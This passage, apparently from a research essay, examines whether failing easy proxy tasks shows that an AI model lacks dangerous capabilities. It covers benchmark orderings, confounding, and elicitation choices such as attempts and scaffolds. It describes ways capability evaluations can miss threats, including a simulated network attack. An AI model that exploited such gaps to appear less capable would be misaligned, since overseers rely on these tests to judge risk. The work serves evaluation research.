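Passing every prerequisite is hard when there are many. A model that passes 95 percent of questions, with its failures scattered at random, would pass all of 16.4 prerequisites 0.95^16.4 = 43 percent of the time. Qwen3's 48.2 percent is therefore not especially low for a model that makes occasional mistakes. The calculation is rough because the number of prerequisites varies. Some questions probably have only one or two, since Mistral 7B failed most of the test but still passed every prerequisite for 8 percent of its correct answers.

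The students may have had fewer prerequisites to pass. Each student attempted only some of the questions, and Cui and colleagues do not explain how they counted prerequisites that a student never attempted. If they left these out, a correct answer may have had only a few prerequisites. Someone who passes each prerequisite 93.6 percent of the time would pass five in a row 72 percent of the time, but 16.4 in a row only 34 percent of the time. Having fewer prerequisites could therefore account for the whole difference between the students and Qwen3 in the last column.

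However, almost none of the students' ratios were below 20 percent, which would be surprising if many students had attempted only one or two prerequisites. The researchers may instead have averaged over students, which would smooth out individual mistakes. Either way, the comparison with a single run of a model is hard to interpret.

The middle column is more informative because the number of prerequisites doesn't affect it in the same way. It also has a natural control, similar to Phillips and Kane's random order, because a model would pass randomly chosen prerequisites about as often as it passes questions in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 84.0 percent of all questions and 84.9 percent of the prerequisites of questions it had solved. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures are 85.0 and 86.2 percent. Knowing that either model solved a question therefore tells us almost nothing about whether it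 passed the prerequisites.

An inability argument makes this inference in reverse, from failure on the prerequisite to failure on the later task. If both kinds of question have average difficulty for Claude, failing a prerequisite lowers Claude's chance of passing the later question only from 84 to about 79 percent. The link is much stronger in the students' results (79.6 percent of all questions and 93.6 percent of prerequisites), though the same doubt applies about how the researchers counted unattempted questions.

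These results count against using a single question as a proxy. They don't refute the prerequisite claim about skills, because each question is an imperfect test of a skill. Claude may have failed a question about fractions even though it can do fractions. To tell a missing skill from a missed question, researchers would need several questions for each skill, as in White and Clark's test.

### Wrong labels and worked examples

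Some of the prerequisites are also wrong. Cui and colleagues checked the labels of 400 questions by hand and found 317 correct, or 79.3 percent. A link between two questions depends on both labels, so if the errors are independent, only 63 percent of links connect two correctly labelled questions. On example problems from the New York standards, where the right skill is known, GPT-4.1-mini was correct in 72 percent of the cases in which it chose a label.

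One question asks how many trees fit along a 24-metre road if they are four metres apart and there is none at either end. GPT-4.1-mini labelled it as a test of measuring length by laying equal units end to end, but the main difficulty is working out that six gaps leave room for only five trees. A model could easily answer six and still be able to measure length. The test would then record a failure on a prerequisite for later questions that depend on measurement.

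Wrong labels do not seem to explain the difference between models and students. When the researchers used only the questions they had verified, Qwen3 passed every prerequisite for 55.7 percent of its correct answers and the students did so for 81.6 percent of theirs, about the same gap as before. The average number of prerequisites fell to 7.7 in this subset. A model with 92.5 percent accuracy and random failures would pass 7.7 prerequisites in a row 55 percent of the time, almost exactly Qwen3's result.

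Cui and colleagues also tested whether examples of a question's prerequisites help a model answer it. They put three worked examples before each of 1,417 questions. Prerequisite examples lowered accuracy by 0.56 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and raised it by 0.70 points for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.50 points for Qwen3. Random examples often helped as much, and examples that required the same skill or resembled the question helped most. The researchers infer that models rely more on matching patterns in the examples than on prerequisite knowledge. But a model that already has the prerequisite skill would gain little from a reminder, so the result can't show that the skill is unnecessary.

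### Whether stronger models solve what weaker ones solve

The models might still share an order of difficulty that differs from the school curriculum. If so, a stronger model should solve nearly everything a weaker one solves. Cui and colleagues measure this with an overlap coefficient, the share of the weaker model's solved questions that the stronger model also solves. By chance, this share would equal the stronger model's accuracy, written *a*, so they correct for it:

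corrected overlap = (overlap − a) / (1 − a)

Suppose the weaker model solves 60 of 100 questions, the stronger one solves 80, and they have 54 in common. The overlap is 0.9 and the corrected overlap is 0.5. The corrected overlap is Loevinger's H with the roles of models and questions exchanged, so a violation is a question that the weaker model solves and the stronger one misses. There are six violations and chance would produce 12, so H is 1 − 6/12 = 0.5.

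For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini, the corrected overlap was 0.38. That would pass Mokken's threshold of 0.3, yet it means that Claude, slightly the weaker of the two, solved roughly 320 questions that GPT-4.1-mini missed. Openly available models overlapped more with each other. Cui and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that these models share much of their training data. Five of the six are also Llama or Qwen models. If they overlap more because they are related, testing an ordering on such models would make it look more reliable than it is.

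The questions solved by different groups of students overlapped almost perfectly, but this comparison is unfair to the models. The researchers sorted students into three groups by accuracy and counted a question as solved if more than half of a group's answers to it were correct. As long as a stronger group does better than a weaker one on every question, the overlap will be perfect, even if many individual students break the order. A fair test would compare individual students with individual models, or groups of students with groups of models.

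### When the question is at fault

Some violations come from faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a strong model that solves the problem gets no credit, while a weak model may get credit for making the same mistake as the key. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) uses this pattern to find bad questions. Its coefficient, inspired by Loevinger's H, measures how well results on one question predict results on another, assuming that success on one never makes success on the other less likely. Questions that fit poorly with the rest go to the top of a list for human review.

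They tested the coefficient on three AI benchmarks in which other researchers had identified flawed questions. It ranked a randomly chosen flawed question as more suspicious than a good one 86 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. It was still among the better methods with only 50 models and 200 questions.

An evaluator who finds a violation should therefore check the question before concluding that the ordering is wrong. But if the evaluator deletes every question that violates the ordering, the remaining questions will fit it even if it is wrong. The evaluator should delete a question only if a reviewer finds a fault in it, such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous instruction, preferably without knowing which models passed. Hardy and colleagues describe their method as a way to decide which questions to review, since a reviewer cannot tell from a low score why a question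 does not fit.

### The best case for a small sample

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZipBench*, found patterns that look much more like a Guttman scale. They took the results of 20 models on each of four well-known benchmarks, estimated the difficulty of every question, and plotted each model's success rate from the easiest questions to the hardest. The curves all had a similar shape. A model passed most of the easy questions, then its success rate dropped around some level of difficulty, and it failed most of the harder ones. For stronger models, the drop came at harder questions.

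This is good evidence that models broadly agree on which questions are hard. It doesn't show that exceptions are rare, because the curves are moving averages. If a model passes 10 percent of the hardest questions, the curve is low at that end, but each of those passes may be an exception. The fitting method also picks the difficulties that best match the models' answers. Related models can also make an ordering look clearer than it is, as happened with the OpenAI models on HELM.

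Huang and colleagues wanted to shorten benchmarks without changing the scores much. Their method needs very few models:

1. Run six "anchor" models with widely separated scores on the full benchmark.
2. Create up to six artificial models by majority vote among groups of anchors, to fill gaps in the range of scores.
3. Use an item response model to give each question a set of five numbers that summarises which models pass it.
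4. Group similar questions, keep one from each group, and weight it by the size of the group.

They applied this to more than 100 benchmarks and then tested other models on the short versions. The short scores typically differed from the full ones by 0.2 to 2 percentage points, and the two rankings of models correlated at about 0.98 on average. The method also worked reasonably well outside the range of the anchors, with an average error of 3.2 points when they built short versions from weaker models and tested stronger ones. An evaluator could reasonably ask why six models are enough here when ten are too few to support a prerequisite claim.

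The test was easier than testing a new lineage, which partly explains the result. The researchers held out individual models, so some of the test models may have been related to the anchors. Their proof that shortening preserves the rankings assumes that the models' scores are independent, which they call an idealization. Anchors with closely clustered scores gave the worst results, and adding more from the same clusters did not make up for it.

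The main reason, though, is that an average can be accurate even when many individual predictions are wrong. If a model that passes 800 of 1,000 questions starts failing 50 of those and passing 50 that it used to fail, its score is still 80 percent and its place in the ranking is the same, although 100 results have changed. If the proxy is among the new failures and the threat task is among the new passes, the model now violates the ordering even though its score has not changed.

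A modest number of varied questions can predict an average well because their errors tend to cancel. Violations of an ordering don't cancel, and shortening a benchmark may even hide them. A question with an unusual pattern of passes belongs to a small group, so the shortening method may drop it in favour of another question, or keep it but give it little weight. That makes sense for estimating a score, but a developer who relies on one proxy task and one threat task needs to know whether that pair violates the ordering.

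### Difficulty for people and for models

Developers often judge which task is easier by how well people do on each. For example, Goemans and colleagues' template for cyber safety cases bases its pass marks on the results of people at different skill levels. This approach makes sense only if tasks that are easier for people are also easier for models.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions on six benchmarks from the results of more than 4,000 models on each. They compared these estimates with features that might make a question hard for people, including its length, its school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak, and the highest were 0.56 for answer length on one set of mathematics problems and 0.49 for reasoning steps on another. On the first set, the number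 of reasoning steps had almost no correlation with difficulty for models (−0.08).

Most of these features are only rough guides to human difficulty, since a long question may be much easier than a short one. For science questions from the ARC benchmark, Kordi and colleagues also had difficulty ratings from experts, but even those correlated weakly with difficulty for models.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) has a much better measure of human difficulty, which is how many of 10,000 players found each word in 58 puzzles from the New York Times game Spelling Bee. Players form words from seven letters and must include one particular letter in every word. Difficulty for players and difficulty for models had a modest positive correlation of 0.28 to 0.42. Some players may have used the game's hints, which could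 make certain words look easier than they are.

Some words broke this pattern sharply. Between 83 and 91 percent of players found "data", "loll" and "acai", but the models missed these words 94 to 98 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini still found 78 percent of the words that use all seven letters. The assumption that any system able to find those long words must also find "data" therefore fits people better than models.

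The study's 39 configurations come from only seven models in three families, and 30 are versions of Qwen3 with different settings. Still, miss rates this high mean that models from all three families usually failed on the same words. Tuck and Verma suggest that models assign low probability to words with unusual spellings, even when the words are common and fit the rules.

Models agree with each other on difficulty more than they agree with people. Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten levels of estimated difficulty, then tested Qwen3 models, which they had not used to make the estimates. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest. This is encouraging for difficulty orderings between large groups of questions, although the models used for the estimates probably included many relatives of Qwen3. It is much weaker evidence about any single pair of tasks, since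 each level's accuracy is an average over many questions.

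## Orderings of broad abilities inferred from leaderboards

Results on single questions are noisy, so many researchers compare benchmark scores instead. Each score averages hundreds or thousands of questions, which removes most of the noise. Researchers have used public leaderboards, which list these scores for thousands of models, to infer which broad abilities go together and which come first. But newer and larger models do better at nearly everything, so two abilities can improve together, and even in a fixed order, without either depending on the other.

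### Most benchmarks rank models similarly

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It made little difference whether both benchmarks tested the same kind of skill, such as coding. Epoch AI reports medians of 0.68 and 0.79 for same-category and mixed pairs, but is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which group.

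Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. The median correlation across many pairs is more reliable than the correlation for any one pair, although the same few models may appear in many pairs.

A correlation of 0.73 also allows many violations. Suppose the scores on two benchmarks follow bell curves with this correlation. If half the models pass the proxy and a fifth pass the threat task, about 8 percent of the models that pass the threat task will fail the proxy.

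Epoch AI also looked for a common factor behind the scores in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models, then a second that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounts for about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to an average of the benchmarks. The second accounts for barely more variation than it would in random data, and the rest look like noise.

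The second component gives high scores to models that are good at computer-based office work and other agent tasks but worse at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Whether agent tasks or advanced mathematics appear harder could therefore depend on whose models the evaluator tests. This is weak evidence about developers in general, because the five Claude models belong to one lineage by the broad definition used here.

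Filling in missing scores may have strengthened both components. Most models lack scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with scores from the five most similar models. This makes the scores more regular, and the models most similar to a Claude model may often be other Claude models.

A different sample can also produce a different number of components. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and Hao (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three abilities: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The statistical fit was below the usual standard in social science, as Burnell and Hao expected with so few models.

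### One deep ability or many trained together

Epoch AI gives two explanations for the dominant component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

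An inability argument is much safer in the deep world, where a model that fails an easy proxy has low ability and will probably fail a harder threat task too. In the contingent world, a developer might train a model for the threat task but not for the proxy.

Benchmark scores can look the same in both worlds. In either one, they might follow the equation

score of model *i* on benchmark *j* = *a*ⱼ*s*ᵢ + noise

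where *a*ⱼ is how strongly benchmark *j* responds to *s*ᵢ. In the deep world, *s*ᵢ is the model's general ability. In the contingent world, it is how much work the developer had put into all the separate abilities by the time it trained the model. The equation predicts the same correlations either way, so more scores of the same kind can't show which world we are in. The worlds differ in what would happen if a developer trained only one of the abilities, which requires an experiment.

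There are historical examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds developers' heavy spending on specialised training data more persuasive, but notes that such data might still improve other skills.

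Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not trained on and checking whether the results follow general capability. It is hard to know which tasks are unusual for a model when its training data are secret. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention, so the well-known exceptions to this pattern may not be typical.

Some methods assume a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on a single numerical scale, which lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks. This helps measure progress over time, but such a scale automatically ranks any two benchmarks whose difficulties differ, so the ranking alone is not evidence that one ability requires another.

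### How release dates create an ordering

Suppose an evaluator has results for fifty older and fifty newer models. Older models pass the proxy 10 percent of the time and never pass the threat task. Newer models pass the proxy 90 percent of the time and the threat task 60 percent. Within each generation, the two results are unrelated.

| | Models | Pass proxy | Pass threat task | Fail proxy, pass threat task |
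|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer | 50 | 45 | 30 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 30 | 3 |

Across all hundred models, the ordering looks strong. More models pass the proxy than the threat task, and three models violate the ordering, compared with 15 expected by chance, so Loevinger's H is 0.8. Only 6 percent of the models that fail the proxy can do the threat task.

Among the newer models, however, H is zero. Three of the five that fail the proxy can do the threat task, the same 60 percent as among those that pass. A developer who uses the full table to clear a new model that fails the proxy would put the risk at 6 percent when it is 60 percent. The older models have the same effect as the ninety weak ones added to the table in the opening section, but any long record of results already contains them.

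The same ordering would appear for almost any two tasks that developers improved models' performance on over the same years, provided that success at one became common before success at the other. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its correlations. Its results for METR's Time Horizons benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models released that far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

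Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has a similar effect. Using more of it usually makes a model better at many tasks. If the proxy needs less compute than the threat task, the two tasks will show a clean ordering across models trained with a wide range of compute, even if the proxy skill contributes nothing to the threat task.

### The same two benchmarks with opposite correlations

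The choice of models can reverse the relationship between two abilities. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face that scores models on six benchmarks, including MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and MuSR, which tests multistep reasoning. Across all 4,576 models, those that scored higher on MATH also tended to score higher on MuSR, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Among 188 models with published scores for each part of the benchmarks, those that scored higher on MATH tended to score lower on MuSR, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

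A common cause such as model size can produce this reversal, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose three small models score 10, 20 and 30 on mathematics and 30, 20 and 10 on multistep reasoning. Three large models score 60, 70 and 80 on mathematics and 80, 70 and 60 on reasoning. Within each size group, models with higher mathematics scores have lower reasoning scores, and the correlation is −1. Across all six models, the correlation is 0.81 because the large models outscore the small ones on both.

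If mathematics is the proxy and reasoning is the threat task, with a pass mark of 50 on each, all three small models fail both tests and all three large models pass both, so there are no violations. If both pass marks rise to 65, two large models still pass the reasoning test, but one of them fails mathematics, which is a violation. At the lower pass mark, the gap between small and large models hid the trade-off between mathematics and reasoning among the large ones.

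Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal on the leaderboard largely to the different mix of model sizes in the two sets. Adjusting for size lowered the correlation to 0.32 among the 3,502 models whose size they could determine, but the correlation among the 188 barely changed, to −0.625. The two sets still disagree after this adjustment, so something else must also contribute. Sha and Zhao suggest selection or training style. The 188 over-represent well-known models, and models may become well known by being unusually good at one thing, while models that are mediocre at everything stay out of the set.

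Another result in the paper may matter more for frontier models. Sha and Zhao calculated an effective number of dimensions for the six scores, which would be 1 if every benchmark ranked the models identically and 6 if the scores varied independently and equally. It was 1.7 over the whole leaderboard. They also sorted the models by average score and repeated the calculation for groups of 500. The number fell from 2.65 in the weakest group to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

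They think the strongest models differ more because their developers had different priorities, such as reasoning or following instructions. If so, an ordering that holds well among middling models might not hold among the best ones. The leaderboard covers openly available models, many of them small, so it provides only indirect evidence about the models that developers need to clear today.

### Why adjusting for compute is difficult

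The obvious remedy is to ask whether two abilities still go together among models with equal compute. A partial correlation estimates this:

r(A, B given C) = (r_AB − r_AC r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

Here A and B are the two scores and C is the logarithm of compute. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.8 with C and nothing else connects them. The correlation between the scores is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the formula correctly reduces it to zero.

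Researchers rarely know the true compute, though, because developers usually keep it secret. If the public estimates correlate at 0.7 with the true values, each score's correlation with the estimated compute is only 0.56. The formula then leaves a correlation of 0.48 between two abilities that have no direct connection.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The report says most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and some used far fewer. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

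If every public estimate of compute were too high by the same factor, the adjustment would still work, because it depends only on differences between models. Errors that affect one developer more than others do cause problems. If researchers overestimate the compute of Claude models but not of their competitors, Claude will seem to do worse than expected on every benchmark, and that common shortfall will look like a connection between the abilities.

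Even an accurate count of operations may be the wrong measure of a model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and training after the base model is finished, which policies based on compute often leave out. A small model that learned from a large one can have skills that its own compute would not predict. Better algorithms also let a newer model do more with the same number of operations.

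Another candidate for adjustment is pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text. In December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and explained that the measure does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with an overall capability index:

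| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have nearly the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but is less capable than o1 or o3. Adjusting for loss would therefore leave most of the difference between these models, and any two abilities that reinforcement learning improved would still appear connected.

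### An order within groups that share a base model

Researchers can avoid estimating pretraining compute by comparing models that developers tuned from the same base, since those models all started from the same pretraining. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, did this with the Open LLM Leaderboard, in an analysis of more than 1,500 models. They treated the base model as a confounder, a common cause that can make two abilities look connected, and tried to recover a causal order among the abilities that remained:

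1. Identify each model's base from its name, architecture and size. Jin and colleagues could do this for 3,360 of the 4,576 models.
2. Group the models by base, and keep the groups whose six scores vary in a similar pattern. Five of the eight largest groups qualified.
3. In each group, find three hidden sources of variation that are as independent of each other as possible.
4. Look for three abilities, calculated from the benchmark scores by the same formula in every group, that form a chain. The first ability depends only on its own source, the second also depends on the first, and the third can depend on both.
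5. Try every way of matching the sources between groups, and keep the one that leaves the least dependence among them.

The method infers the direction of the chain from differences between the groups. If ability A influences B more strongly in models tuned from Llama than in those tuned from Qwen, the formula for B's independent source will include a different amount of A in each group. The formula for A's source will be the same in both, apart from its scale, because nothing influences A. The method therefore places the ability whose formula changes least at the start of the chain.

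The best fit left out Qwen2-7B and used four groups: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The remaining dependence among the sources was 0.04, where zero is perfect. Jin and colleagues identified the first ability as general reasoning, the second as instruction following and the third as advanced mathematics, because each closely tracked a benchmark for that skill. They found that general reasoning depends mostly on pretraining, while later training can improve instruction following much more.

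This evidence is weaker than the large number of models suggests. Data from more than 1,500 models can show the variation within groups quite precisely, but the order depends on comparing four groups from two developers. The method's mathematical guarantee needs at least as many groups as abilities, and four is only one more than the minimum. Jin and colleagues also selected the groups partly by how well they fitted. The method assumes that the abilities form a causal chain, so it would return an order even if none existed, and a poor fit would be the only sign of the error.

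The name of the second ability is also somewhat misleading, because its formula gives a weight of 0.93 to IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, but also 0.77 to the mathematics score. A link from this mixture to mathematics isn't the same as a link from instruction following alone.

Sharing a base does not remove every common cause either. Jin and colleagues note that people may have chosen Qwen more often for mathematical projects because it responds well to that kind of training. Their groups separate Qwen from Llama, but within a group, a skilled team might still improve instruction following and mathematics separately, and the two scores would rise together.

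### Training on instructions to test the link

Jin and colleagues checked the link from instruction following to mathematics by training models on IFEval's prompts, with answers written by GPT-4. These models included Gemma-2-9B, which was not among the four base models in the main analysis.

| Base model | Instruction following, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Fitted effect on mathematics |
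|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.12 → 0.50 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.23 → 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.36 → 0.55 | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.16 → 0.63 | 0.13 → 0.12 | none |

The last column is the expected rise in the mathematics score for each point of the second ability. If we treat that ability as the IFEval score, the causal model predicts that the mathematics score will rise by about ten percentage points for each of the first three models. The two Qwen models gained five and three points, and the Llama model gained nothing. Jin and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial and consistent with the causal link. The Qwen scores moved in the predicted direction, but the Llama and Gemma results do not support a general rule.

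Part of the shortfall may arise because the models were trained on the same prompts that the researchers then used to score them, which probably raised their instruction-following scores more than the underlying skill. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the Qwen gains could come from formatting, since a model that follows instructions better may write its answer in the required format more often and so score higher without being better at mathematics.

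Even a reliable gain would not show that instruction following is a prerequisite for mathematics. After training, Gemma scored 0.63 on instructions and 0.12 on mathematics, while the untrained Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.36 and 0.29. With pass marks of 0.4 for instructions and 0.2 for mathematics, the Qwen model would violate the prerequisite by passing mathematics but failing instructions. An arrow in a causal model means that raising one ability tends to raise another, but the second ability may also have other sources.

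### Adding base models changes the first ability

When Jin and colleagues added two more groups of models to the analysis, tuned from Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the first ability, which had represented general reasoning, now represented a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills such as instruction following. The second and third abilities stayed much the same, and so did the link between them, although it became weaker for the Llama models.

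The researchers trace the change to two combinations of scores that fit the first position about equally well, and say it is hard to argue for one over the other. The new groups were also small, with 65 and 94 models, while each of the original four had more than 150. The link from instruction following to mathematics is therefore the more stable result. The claim that general reasoning comes first depends on which base models they include.

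The result also depends on which tuned models are included. Some models on the leaderboard do worse on average than the base they came from. Excluding them raised the remaining dependence among the sources from 0.04 to 0.13, so the chain fitted less well. The effect of the first ability on the second fell from 2.76 to 0.59 for Llama-3-8B and from 1.70 to −0.18 for Qwen2.5-14B. The formula for the first ability also changed somewhat, so the figures are hard to compare exactly. But much of the original link probably came from failed tuning, which can damage reasoning and instruction following together. Such a link would be weak evidence of the order in which successful training builds them.

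Jin and colleagues also tried other sets of benchmarks. On an older version of the leaderboard, the chain ran from truthfulness to general reasoning to mathematics. They then used three mathematics tests from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, with models tuned from three bases. College mathematics came before elementary and high-school mathematics, an order they call counterintuitive. The remaining dependence was 0.02, half that of the main result, so by the method's own measure this chain fits better than the one that starts with general reasoning.

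## How unequal testing effort changes who passes

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, but also because the prompt was confusing, it had no suitable tool, or it ran out of time. Studies of single questions and of leaderboards usually treat failure as a lack of ability. Good elicitation makes the other kinds of failure less common, but evaluators rarely put the same effort into every task and every model.

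### False violations and hidden ones

Suppose a test misses a skill that a model has with probability m. If m is 10 percent for the proxy and the prerequisite claim is true, about one in ten models that pass the threat task will fail the proxy and look like a violation. If the true violation rate is π, the share that look like violations is

apparent violation rate = π + (1 − π)m

An evaluator who sees a rate of 10 percent can't tell whether a tenth of the capable models lack the proxy skill or the proxy test was done carelessly. Statistical tests that allow for measurement error, such as White and Clark's, help with random errors but not with a faulty setup.

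Weak elicitation on the threat task hides violations, because a violation appears in the table only if the model passes that task. Suppose four models are real violations, and the threat test misses the ability half the time. On average only two of the four will show up, and there is a 6 percent chance that none will. Weak elicitation also shrinks the sample of informative models. If only 15 of 30 capable models pass the threat task, and all 15 pass the proxy, the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is 18 percent, compared with 9.5 percent if all 30 pass both.

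The misses may not be random either. A model that violates the ordering does the threat task by an unusual route, while evaluators design their prompts and tools for the routes they expect. If they expect attackers to exploit software flaws, they may supply tools for that but none for guessing passwords. Models that could take over a network through weak passwords would then fail the threat task, and the evaluators would find no violations because they had designed the test assuming there were none.

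Unequal effort can even reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose every model from companies A and B can do both tasks, but evaluators test A's models more carefully on the proxy and B's on the threat task.

| Company | Pass proxy | Pass threat task | Look like violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 2.5% |
| B | 60% | 90% | 36% |

The proxy looks much easier for A's models and the threat task looks much easier for B's, although no model lacks either skill.

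### How many attempts are enough

A model that succeeds on 10 percent of its attempts will fail a one-attempt test 90 percent of the time. If it gets ten independent attempts, it will fail all of them about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10).

| Success rate per attempt | Fails 1 attempt | Fails all 10 | Fails all 30 | Fails all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |
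| 30% | 70% | 3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The last row resembles a real case from April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. If its true success rate was 30 percent, an evaluator who made only one attempt would probably have concluded that the model couldn't complete the attack.

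Giving the two tasks different numbers of attempts distorts the table further. Suppose a model solves the proxy on half its attempts and the threat task on a fifth. With one attempt at each, it looks like a violation 10 percent of the time. That rises to 45 percent with one attempt at the proxy and ten at the threat task, and falls to 0.02 percent with ten at the proxy and one at the threat task. Evaluators may retry the threat task because they care more about it, or run it only once because it takes longer and costs more.

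A run of failures is also weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than it seems. By the formula used for zero violations, a model that fails ten attempts out of ten could still have a success rate of up to 26 percent. It takes 299 failures in a row to bring that bound below 1 percent.

These figures assume independent attempts, so they don't apply to a model that misunderstands the instructions every time. Extra attempts can also produce false passes. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94 percent chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries. False passes are much less of a problem in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model is very unlikely to guess the long hidden string.

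### What repeated runs reveal

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, measured how much results vary between runs. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks, which mostly covered coding but also reasoning, medicine and other areas. A model's reliability score on a question is 100 percent if it always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. The average score was 83.1 percent, with GPT-5-mini highest at 90.2 and GLM-4.6 lowest at 76.3.

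With an average reliability of 83.1 percent, a single run produces the model's less common result about 8 percent of the time, so a miss rate near 10 percent is realistic for a test with one attempt. The miss rate will be higher for questions near the limit of a model's ability, where passes and failures are more evenly mixed. Fowler and colleagues found no significant correlation between reliability and accuracy, so evaluators can't assume that better models need fewer runs.

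The paper's subtitle states that benchmarks miss 82 percent of model performance. This figure compares the best single model on each benchmark with all 21 models working together:

| | Average accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one run | 82.4% | none |
| Best model for each question, chosen in advance | 88.8% | 54% |
| Best answer from one run of every model | 91.7% | 66% |
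| Best answer from ten runs of every model | 95.2% | 82% |

Most of the improvement comes from pooling different models, so it doesn't show how much evaluators underestimate any one of them. Going from one run to ten shows the effect of repetition, which removes about two-fifths of the remaining errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models carry out tasks on a computer's command line, the extra runs raised the pool's success rate from 57 to 74 percent.

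The last two rows also assume a judge that picks out the correct answer whenever there is one. An attacker has something close to that when they can run a program to see whether it opens a locked system. Having one good answer among ten helps much less when the attacker can try a plan only once.

### Passing once and passing every time

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a pass. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in families of four close variants, and tested 18 models on them. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

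The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. They passed every family when one success over several tries was enough, and 85.8 percent of families on average when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Among all 18 models, the difference between pass rates under the lenient and strict rules ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

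An evaluator who applied the strict rule to the proxy and the lenient rule to the threat task would create false violations. If the proxy were a typical family from this exam, about one in seven of the best models' results would be failures on tasks they can do. The figure would be lower for easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

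For an inability argument, the lenient rule makes more sense on both tasks. An attacker can often try again, so one success on the threat task shows that the threat is possible. One success on the proxy task shows that the model has that skill at least some of the time. The rule also makes the proxy harder to fail, so a developer will clear fewer models by mistake.

### Prompts, tools and reasoning budgets

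Most tests of longer tasks put a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions that require skills such as web browsing and reading files. One was a simple loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting. Another had the model write a plan and then carry it out. The third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. Five models had three attempts at each question with each scaffold.

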